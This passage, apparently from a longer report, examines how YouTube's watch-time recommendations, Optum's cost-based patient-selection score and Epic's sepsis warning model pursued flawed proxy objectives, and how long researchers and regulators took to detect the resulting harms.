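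Chaslot's dates are inconsistent. The 2019 essay says that raising time spent "seemed harmless" in 2010 and 2011. According to a press profile quoted in the blog post *But there are so many of them*, he grasped the severity of the problem only in 2014, when the man beside him on a bus in France watched one video after another about a government plot to kill a quarter of the population. Perhaps he worried about narrow recommendations while at YouTube and about conspiracy theories later. He had moved from YouTube to another part of Google before March 2012, so whatever he told his manager was a warning before launch and does not count as detection in use.

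From 2016 Chaslot ran software that opened a video and then repeatedly clicked the "Up next" suggestion, and he published the results on a website, AlgoTransparency. For search phrases such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming", the suggestions led to conspiracy, anti-science or anti-media videos. On 1 April 2018 the most common words in the top recommendations for "is the earth flat or round" included "flat", "proof" and "secret". Chaslot's explanation was that people who believe everyone else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube, which would increase watch time.

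The results come from the live system, so they are good evidence of what it was recommending, although Chaslot chose the search phrases and a program that always takes the next suggestion isn't a typical viewer. YouTube answered that the system had "changed substantially" since Chaslot's time and now took satisfaction into account too. That did not explain why it was still recommending flat-earth videos.

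The press took up the subject in 2018. That March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube always recommended videos more extreme than the political content she had searched for, according to CJR (Columbia Journalism Review). Her warning was based on one person's experience. Bergen and Shaw report that critics inside YouTube also said the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, but they don't say when the critics spoke up. Engineers began changing the algorithm after the 2016 US election because its tendency to steer people towards divisive or false videos had become clear, according to a New York Times analysis excerpted in AllSides' *YouTube Cut Down Misinformation. Then It Boosted Fox News* (2020).

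### Demoting "borderline" videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth claims and false accounts of 9/11. Human evaluators rate sample videos against public guidelines, and a model trained on their ratings scores the rest. The videos stay on the site, and a channel's subscribers may still see them recommended.

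BuzzFeed News published an investigation of YouTube's recommendations the day before the announcement, according to Kelleher's *Up Next* (2019). MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019) also mentions reporting by The Atlantic. YouTube can't have built a rating system in a day, so BuzzFeed's investigation may have affected the timing of the announcement but probably not the decision. Chaslot called the decision "a historic victory", according to Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019).

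In June 2019 YouTube said that viewing of this content from US recommendations had fallen by more than half. YouTube's copy of the statement, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, reports a drop in watch time, while Google's copy, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), reports a drop in views. By December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube reported that this content's watch time from recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to had fallen 70%. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* bases that figure on a comparison of four weeks in September and October 2019 with January. By March 2021 YouTube had extended the demotion to every market.

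These percentages come from YouTube's own classifier, and outsiders can't check what it misses. The company also said borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing. But changes to the ranking cut non-subscribed viewing of this content by 70%, which means the ranking had been supplying most of that viewing. It was still doing so two to three years after YouTube introduced satisfaction signals, so watch time can't be the only cause.

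### Whether recommendations led viewers to extremes

Critics also made the larger claim that YouTube drew ordinary people step by step into extremism. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) followed people who commented on political videos and found them moving towards alt-right channels. It also simulated paths through the recommendations, since comments don't show what led people to a channel. Alt-right channels had nearly one comment for every five views in 2018, so following commenters picks up the most committed viewers rather than typical ones.

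Audits with automated accounts have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that trained 100,000 accounts to imitate people of different political leanings. It found that recommendations from channels linked to extremist or conspiratorial content increased, particularly for accounts with far-right viewing habits. An analysis of recommendations among 800 political channels found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. These results can both be correct, because the first concerns what YouTube recommends to the few people who already watch far-right videos.

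*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports two studies of browsing records, which show what real people watched. In one, covering more than 300,000 users, a significant percentage moved from moderate to extreme videos. In the other, 9.2% of 915 users watched at least one video from an extreme channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations that users followed led to one. The second study is the strongest evidence against the "rabbit hole". But browsing records can't separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own choices, according to the same paper.

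Research cited in *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) found that most people who watch far-right videos reach them through search, the home page or an outside link, and not by following chains of recommendations. This finding is also often used in YouTube's defence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the home page is itself made up largely of recommendations. People who arrive from there did not come through the "Up next" panel, but the ranking system may still have led them to the videos.

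In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 US adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected a year of YouTube viewing data. Among other things, the surveys asked whether people would support groups that break the law or use violence for their cause. The study compared 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with 286 whose answers had barely changed. The videos the first group watched scored 6.8% higher for angry language and 13% higher for grievance. Channels especially popular with that group produced content that was 39.8% angrier. Over time, what channels produced influenced viewing more than viewing influenced production, although the taste for anger among people who became more extreme also influenced what channels made.

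The study covered only 52 people, and its significance tests assume that thousands of videos resampled from their histories are independent. Their exposure to angry videos also fell by 31% between the first and last quarters, which is hard to reconcile with a steady slide toward such videos. The study doesn't separate recommended videos from those people looked for, so it can't show whether the ranking was responsible. It is better evidence that creators adapt to what their audience rewards, the effect Facebook's researchers feared in their own feed.

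YouTube says the published research shows that its recommendations don't steer people towards extreme content. Much of that research can't settle what happened before 2019. Chandio and Nithyanand's viewing records, for example, begin after the demotion had reached every market. Lewis (2020) argues in *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* that the debate over the algorithm ignores the rest of the platform.

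### Dating the discovery

Different faults were diagnosed on different dates, so the table counts months from March 2012, when watch time became the main signal.

| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | YouTube demotes tabloid videos | 34–45 |
| 2016 | YouTube adds satisfaction signals; Chaslot starts tracking recommendations | 46–57 |
| April 2018 | MIT Technology Review describes Chaslot's results | 73 |
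| January 2019 | YouTube announces the demotion of borderline videos | 82 |

If the fault is that people watch things they don't value, YouTube found that too, by 2016 at the latest, after no more than 57 months. The company gave this date only in hindsight and has published none of the evidence from that time.

If the fault is that the ranking promoted conspiracy videos, Chaslot's tracking is the first evidence taken from the system. That puts the diagnosis between 2016 and April 2018, a lag of 46 to 73 months. His data don't separate watch time from the other signals, so this diagnosis is less specific than the one for clicks. YouTube's repair followed in the US nine to 36 months after the diagnosis. The promotion of conspiracy videos may not have been a fault in 2012, when the company's stated aim was to keep viewers entertained. Recommending flat-earth videos to people who enjoyed them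 would have met that aim, and YouTube only later made keeping misinformation out of recommendations part of it.

No one has shown that ranking by watch time turned ordinary viewers into extremists. The studies support a narrower effect on people who already watched extremist videos, and none of them compares watch-time ranking with an alternative on the same viewers.

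## Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need, 2002–2019

Hospitals and insurers in the US used a commercial score to decide which patients got extra medical help. The score predicted how much each person's care would cost in the following year. Few patients knew it existed, so they had little chance to object, whereas Facebook and YouTube users could complain about what they were shown. In 2019, more than 16 years after the score's first known sale, researchers showed that it was passing over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

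### How the score picked patients

Care-management programmes give people with complex health needs extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems have to choose whom to enrol. Ideally they would pick the patients the programme would help most, but that requires estimating how each person would do with and without it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) describes how health systems usually simplify the problem by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. They then only have to predict needs, and software companies sell them scores for this purpose.

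The researchers did not name the company behind the score they studied. Optum, a division of the insurance group UnitedHealth, acknowledged that it was Optum's software, according to MarketBeat's *Racial bias in health care software aids whites over blacks* (2019). The product is called Impact Pro. Wickstrom (2011), a vice-president at the company, gave a worked example of its score in a presentation, *Predictive Models*. The software reads a year of insurance claims, looks for about 900 possible markers of risk and adds up the weights of those it finds:

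| Marker | Weight | Predicted cost next year |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.4538 | $1,851 |
| Severe diabetes | 0.7361 | $3,003 |
| Hospital stay for diabetes in the last three months | 2.5547 | $10,423 |
| Heart failure | 0.8239 | $3,362 |
| More severe heart failure | 0.2214 | $903 |
| Frequent care for heart failure in the last three months | 1.4779 | $6,030 |
| Man aged 55 to 64 | 0.6666 | $2,720 |
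| Total | 6.9344 | $28,292 |

The hospital stay and the frequent care for heart failure account for 58% of this man's score. Both are signs of illness, but they also show that he got treatment. A man of the same age, with the same diagnoses and severity, who had not recently been to a hospital or seen his doctors often would score 2.9, with a predicted cost of $11,839. That may well be an accurate forecast of his bills.

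The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients at or above the 55th percentile, the primary-care doctor received some background data and a prompt to consider enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the score's stated goal is to predict complex health needs, and Wickstrom lists managing "the right patients, at the right time" among its uses. The true objective is therefore to find people with complex health needs, and the proxy is next year's medical spending.

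### When cost became the proxy

The first known sale of Impact Pro for finding high-risk patients dates from September 2002. On September 10, the insurance news site ThinkAdvisor reported that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana had agreed to use the software to find members likely to develop catastrophic health problems and offer them care management. The seller was the original developer, Integrated Healthcare Information Services, which later became part of Ingenix and then of Optum. Wickstrom dates the initial release to 2001, so the product may have had earlier customers.

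The product spread quickly. In October 2003 the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, whose 42 member companies covered more than 88.7 million people, licensed it for care and disease management, according to Healthcare IT News' *Predictive modeling gains adherents*. Tech Monitor reported that the insurer Trustmark planned to use it both to find members at risk and to help with actuarial analysis. Actuaries forecast spending to set premiums, and insurers already have the bills, so a company selling one product for both jobs had good reason to predict cost.

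None of these early reports mentions what the score predicted. The oldest firm evidence is Winkelman and Mehmud's *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment* (2007), a study for the Society of Actuaries that began in May 2006. They ran Impact Pro and other products on claims from 2003 and compared the scores with each person's costs in 2004. Impact Pro did best of the nine products that didn't use past spending as an input. They list care management among the uses of such tools, but they focused on underwriting and payment, and the software had different weights for different uses. Wickstrom's 2011 example is the earliest that explicitly shows the care-management version predicting cost.

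The model probably used cost as a stand-in for health need from the beginning. In August 2003, Ellis wrote in *Applying Diagnosis-Based Predictive Models to Group Underwriting* that most studies of such models examined how well they predicted people's expected use of health care. But the 2002 date rests on an inference about the label, the quantity a model learns to predict.

### What the hospital's records showed

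Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in blood-sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in mortality, if results from other studies apply to these patients.

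By contrast, the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The researchers' test for bias was whether people with the same score R have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

$$E[Y\mid R,\text{White}]=E[Y\mid R,\text{Black}]$$

The equation roughly holds if Y is cost, and fails if Y is health.

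The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their bills were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system. They note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Impact Pro did not use race as an input, but leaving race out couldn't help because the label reflected unequal access to care.

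Obermeyer and colleagues call the use of cost as a stand-in for health need label choice bias. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract of the research, distinguishes it from bias due to badly measured labels. Insurers measure spending very accurately, but it is the wrong quantity for finding the sickest people.

The study's best-known finding is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses patients' actual health in the year the score is supposed to predict, which can't be known when the score is calculated. So 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as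 a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

The study also did not measure harm directly. Brian Powers, one of its authors, told HMP Global Learning Network that there is "moderate quality evidence" that care management improves patients' self-reported health and, in some cases, prevents emergency visits and admissions. It's reasonable to think that people passed over for it lost something, but nobody knows how much.

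### Why the usual test passed the score

Vendors and actuaries usually judge these scores by R-squared, the share of the variation in people's costs that the predictions explain. If person $i$ costs $C_i$, the model predicts $\hat{C}_i$ and the average cost is $\bar{C}$, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (C_i-\hat{C}_i)^2}{\sum_i (C_i-\bar{C})^2}$$

This formula doesn't include health. In an invented example, one patient has four chronic conditions, sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. Another has five, struggles to get time off work for appointments and costs $10,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly has a perfect R-squared of 1, but it ranks the healthier patient first. More data or a better model would not change the order.

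Nine years after Winkelman and Mehmud, Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, compared more than 40 models for the Society of Actuaries, including Impact Pro. They warned against relying on R-squared alone and broke the results down by health condition, age, sex, region and cost. But they compared predicted cost with actual cost and left out models that predict other outcomes, such as hospital admission. They did not break the results down by race. If they had, Impact Pro would probably have passed, because its cost predictions at the hospital were accurate for both Black and white patients.

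The vendor, Ingenix, knew that a test was missing. In its formal reply to the 2007 study, it pointed out that the study had focused on underwriting and payment, and it called the use of these models in care management, including their accuracy there, an "equally important area for investigation". It's unclear whether the company followed this up. In 2011 Wickstrom still presented progress on the care-management model as a rise in R-squared, from 22.9% to 26.0% between two versions.

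Obermeyer and colleagues could run a different test because they had the claims data that went into the score, the quantity it was trained to predict, the scores themselves, and medical records of health outcomes, all for the same patients. Researchers usually lack a commercial algorithm's inputs and objective and have to infer how it works. Obermeyer's team got access through a hospital that used the score. They had no contact with the vendor until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

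When the researchers contacted the vendor, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. So by 2019 the company had records of race and illness for millions of people and could have found the problem without a hospital's help, which makes this a case of what Bajaj calls incidental blindness.

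### Changing the label

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers used the same method to train three new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. They tested the models on the third of the records they had held back. The first model predicted total cost, and the second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

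| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar on the first three measures, so a vendor could defend any of the labels. The Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, where it reaches 26.7%. That is a more realistic estimate of what relabelling could do than 46.5%, because the model had to predict illness in advance.

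The researchers then worked with the vendor on its national data. They kept Impact Pro's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This result comes from an experiment on past data, not from a product in use.

### Earlier signs

Some years earlier, Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group that used the score, had mapped the patients with high scores and found many of them in the region's wealthier neighbourhoods, according to Awesome Capital's *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), a blog's copy of a trade-press article. "That made us uncomfortable with just using the tool," said Christine Vogeli, who directed evaluation and research for population health at Partners. The article, from November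 2019, dates the mapping only to "a few years ago". Partners kept the score but added clinical information, such as whether someone had several chronic conditions or had missed appointments, and left the final decision to primary-care doctors.

A map of neighbourhoods doesn't show that the cost label was at fault, so this counts only as a warning. Vogeli, who raised the doubt, later co-wrote the Science study that confirmed it.

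Actuaries also came close to identifying the problem. Kane (2008), who worked for a rival vendor, told a conference that the goal of predictive modelling is to forecast claims in dollars "by any means necessary", while risk adjustment measures differences in health status. This distinction could have led someone to ask which of the two a care-management programme needs. But Kane offered no evidence that any score led programmes to choose the wrong patients, so his remark does not count as a diagnosis under the rule for theoretical weaknesses.

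The conference abstract of 29 January 2019 was the first public diagnosis. It reports the bias, identifies cost as the label and calls the objective function the "root cause". It doesn't name the vendor, but it puts the number of people affected at over 70 million. Obermeyer also spoke about the project that summer and described the developer as a subsidiary of an insurance company. This description and the 70 million figure led WIRED to Optum, which advertised that its product managed that many lives. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), a press digest, puts the number of people affected at 100 million.

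The detection lag depends on which evidence for the start of deployment is accepted:

| Evidence | Start | Months to January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Pro's first release | 2001 | 205–216 |
| First known sale for care management | September 2002 | 196 |
| Version that actuaries tested on cost | May 2006 | 152 |
| First explicit cost label for care management | November 2011 | 86 |

The best estimate of the lag is 196 months, or a little over 16 years. If the diagnosis dates from the Science paper, the lag is 205 months, about 17 years. Even on the strictest reading, it is more than seven years. The disclosure lag is zero, although the researchers must have known the result for some time before the conference.

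### New York's letter and UnitedHealth's reply

The January abstract seems to have prompted no official action, but regulators responded to the Science paper almost at once. On 25 October 2019 Linda Lacewell, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them. They argued that state law bars insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth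 algorithm after racial bias claims*.

UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that Impact Pro's cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, and that the cost score was only one of many things to consider, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

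The first part of this reply is true, but nobody had claimed that the model predicted cost badly. The company had been selling the score as a way to find patients who needed care management, and in its reply it treated cost as though it had been the objective all along. UnitedHealth was less defensive in private. Obermeyer told WIRED that the company had confirmed the problem and was working to address it.

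The better argument for cost as a label is that care-management programmes are partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made the vendor's choice reasonable. Their conference abstract traces the problem to a difference between what insurers and hospitals want and what society wants. Cost is the right label for a hospital that only wants to find its most expensive patients. But the evidence on these programmes is that they don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent health crises, so even a hospital that wanted to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs.

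The point about doctors also has some merit, because a biased score does less damage when few patients qualify solely because of a high score. Vogeli said that only about 15% of the candidates for Partners' programme qualified that way.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors at the hospital they studied made up for very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random within each band of the score, at the same rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the people with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. Doctors may know their own patients well, but they can't easily tell which people the score has ranked too low.

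Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked whether the fault was in the tool or in how the hospital had used it. She told Fierce Healthcare that best practice is to combine several kinds of information, and that giving up such tools would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Obermeyer did not want to give them up either. He said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that developers should run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

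It's unclear how New York's investigation ended. The Department of Financial Services later issued general guidance on AI in insurance, drafted in January 2024 and adopted that July with minimal changes, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers must look for a less biased alternative if a test shows that a system disproportionately affects one group. This requirement might have led an insurer to the relabelling experiment. But the guidance is for companies the department supervises, and a hospital chose the patients in the study.

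### What changed after 2019

Partners stopped using Optum's score for its programme in 2019, before November, and switched to a tool that relies only on patients' chronic conditions. That ended one customer's reliance on the cost label within nine months of the conference abstract, and perhaps before the abstract appeared.

The vendor's correction is much harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped to put the improvements into a future version, but Optum would not tell the trade press whether it would adopt them. Optum's *Symmetry Risk Engine*, a November 2022 white paper on the software behind Impact Pro, still offered cost predictions as "one component in identifying candidates for care management programs". The engine also had models for hospital admission and avoidable emergency visits, and its risk markers included some social factors. Optum described an internal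 board that reviews its models for unintended consequences.

The avoidable-emergency model resembles the avoidable-cost label in the researchers' experiment, so customers who used it to select patients would probably have reduced the gap, but Optum left that choice to them. The white paper's worked example is also a total cost score, for a 62-year-old woman, and a quarter of the score comes from her frequent recent contact with doctors about diabetes. Optum still judged its cost models by R-squared, as it had in 2007. The white paper doesn't list a model that predicts illness itself or the combined index that had cut the bias by 84%, and it's unclear whether Optum ever sold either.

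A partial correction was therefore available by November 2022, 46 months after the diagnosis. A full correction has no documented date.

Ross, a reporter for the health news site STAT, found in October 2020 that at least half a dozen common products from Optum's competitors predicted cost in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used products warned customers about racial disparities. In one case, a White patient's score was four times that of a Black patient with very similar health problems.

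One rival, the consulting firm Milliman, did test its own models. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two scores that the firm sells for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Among the top 3% of scores from one model, Black members had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White members of similar ages had 21.7. Rode and Leida think they found no bias because the models, although they predict cost, don't use past spending as an input and make little use of records of past procedures.

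Rode and Leida's data suggest another explanation. In the age-matched sample, Black members had almost the same number of conditions as White members, 9.4 against 9.3, but cost more, at $978 a month against $915. The cost label was biased at the hospital because Black patients there had cost less than equally ill White patients. It probably would not cause the same bias in Milliman's sample, so the test can't show that the firm's design would prevent it elsewhere. Rode and Leida also had only claims data, so they couldn't check for undiagnosed illness or compare laboratory results.

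Cost also remained the standard in research. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022), a study of how to choose patients for care management, added social data and AI to the usual insurance claims data. It measured success by how accurately the models identified people with high future spending.

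## Epic's sepsis warning score, 2017–2022

Epic sells the software that many US hospitals use for patient records, and it added a score meant to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis. Like the cost-based score, this one learned from billing records. About four years after the launch, researchers at one customer hospital published a test in which the score missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

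In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the US, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, and doctors still disagree about how to define the condition.

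### What the score learned to predict

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold chosen by their hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

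A sepsis warning is meant to find patients who are about to develop sepsis, early enough for doctors to treat them sooner. Epic's model was trained to predict a billing code for sepsis. A critic quoted by MedCity News (2021) described it as "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". Hospitals bill for sepsis when their doctors have recognized and treated it, so a patient whose sepsis nobody diagnosed counts as healthy in the data. The code also gives little information about when the sepsis began, which matters for an early warning.

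Epic made this worse by including antibiotic orders among the score's inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan professor who studied the score, said it was in effect trying to predict what doctors were already doing.

### How a score can follow the doctors

Such a score can pass a test without helping anyone. In a hypothetical case, a patient's hospital sends an alert when her score reaches six.

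| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | She has a fever and a fast pulse | 3 |
| 9:30 | A doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics | |
| 9:40 | The software counts the new orders and sends an alert | 7 |
| 10:25 | A blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, so she meets the criteria for sepsis | |

Researchers usually count a prediction as early if it comes before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. By that standard the alert came 45 minutes early, but the doctor had acted ten minutes before it. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, meaning that an input reveals the answer, in this case because someone who already suspected sepsis entered it.

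The usual measure of such a score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Because each patient has many scores, researchers normally take the highest one before some cut-off time $T$:

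$$s_i=\max_{t<T_i}\text{score}_i(t),\qquad \text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{sepsis}}>s_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

The result depends heavily on $T$. If $T$ is 10:25, the invented patient's score is seven and she counts as a success, but if $T$ is 9:30, her score is three and she counts as a miss.

### The Michigan test

The first outside test on record is *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (February 2019), from a five-hospital system in Colorado. In that test, the score was "moderately accurate" and better than the hospitals' existing early-warning system, though that system may have been weak.

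In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published a larger test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in JAMA Internal Medicine. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified 2,552 sepsis cases using criteria from two federal health agencies instead of billing codes.

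The score's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 that Epic had reported. At Michigan's threshold of six, the score caught 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%). Some news stories mistook the AUROC figures for the share of cases caught. The score triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

The score did better than chance. It flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases, while random alerts to the same share of patients would have caught about 18%. But staff had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the score rarely found cases they hadn't noticed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Doctors also quickly treated most of the patients the score missed, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *A Hospital Algorithm Designed to Predict a Deadly Condition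 Misses Most Cases*.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic's analysis was correct but rested on a definition of sepsis that was "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful. A later study supports him. Dutta and colleagues note that researchers who identified sepsis by diagnosis codes at a hospital that used the score got an AUROC of 0.83. The hospitals also differed, so the definition may not fully explain the difference between 0.83 and 0.63.

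### Counting only the predictions made in time

The 2021 test still counted any alert that came before the patient met the criteria, even if treatment had begun. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, closed this loophole. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate (a sign of poor circulation) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers took the first such order as the moment when someone suspected sepsis, and tested the score with three cut-offs:

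| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The results in the first row look impressive. In the last row, the score did slightly worse than chance, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

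The decline in Epic's AUROC could also reflect how little the record contains early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So some of the decline comes from thin records, and the rest probably comes from missing clues about what doctors were thinking.

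Epic's AUROC was 0.61 for scores before the first order for fluids, but 0.53 for scores before the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. This fits the idea that the score was picking up doctors' suspicion. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, "We suspect that some of the health data" encodes this suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

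The 0.47 may slightly understate the score's accuracy, because the method uses each patient's highest score, and a patient treated within hours of arrival has had fewer chances to score high than one who stays four days without treatment. The study also covers the same hospital as the 2021 test, and some of the same patients, so it isn't independent evidence that the score performed badly elsewhere. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the score at other sites in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. They found that at two county emergency departments still using the original version in 2023, it caught 14.7% of cases, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

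### Why hospitals used it without a published test

Epic did not have to prove to a regulator that the score worked. Before its release, the tool had no Food and Drug Administration review, third-party test or randomized trial, according to STAT's *Epic's AI shows need for stronger oversight* (2022). The 2021 paper, quoted in ACSH's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*, attributes the problem to "loose federal regulations" and the ease of switching on a score already in the record system. It also describes an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents that no outside scientist had reviewed.

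Epic also had commercial leverage because it sold its own models and controlled the software through which hospitals would have to run any rival's. Singh argued that this dual role meant Epic's models should get more scrutiny, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports. On 26 July 2021 STAT revealed that Epic gave financial incentives to health systems that used its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments were as high as $1 million, according to a commentary in the AI Incident Database.

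A hospital that wanted to test the score for itself needed its own definition of sepsis, a way to apply it to thousands of records, and analysts to compare the results with the stored scores. Most hospitals, unlike Michigan's, are not part of a research university with staff whose job is this kind of analysis.

During the first wave of COVID-19, nurses at Michigan reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable", Singh said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the score routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals reported benefits for patients after adjusting the score, but the adjustment took at least a year.

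These complaints count only as warnings, because ward staff couldn't see the label the model had learned from. Missed cases are especially hard to notice because the software gives no alert when it misses one.

### Epic's defence

Epic told the press in 2021 that the Michigan study "did not take into account the analysis and required fine tuning" that should come before real use. It also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs, that the score helped clinicians intervene early, and that the score had been more accurate than the comparison system in the Colorado test.

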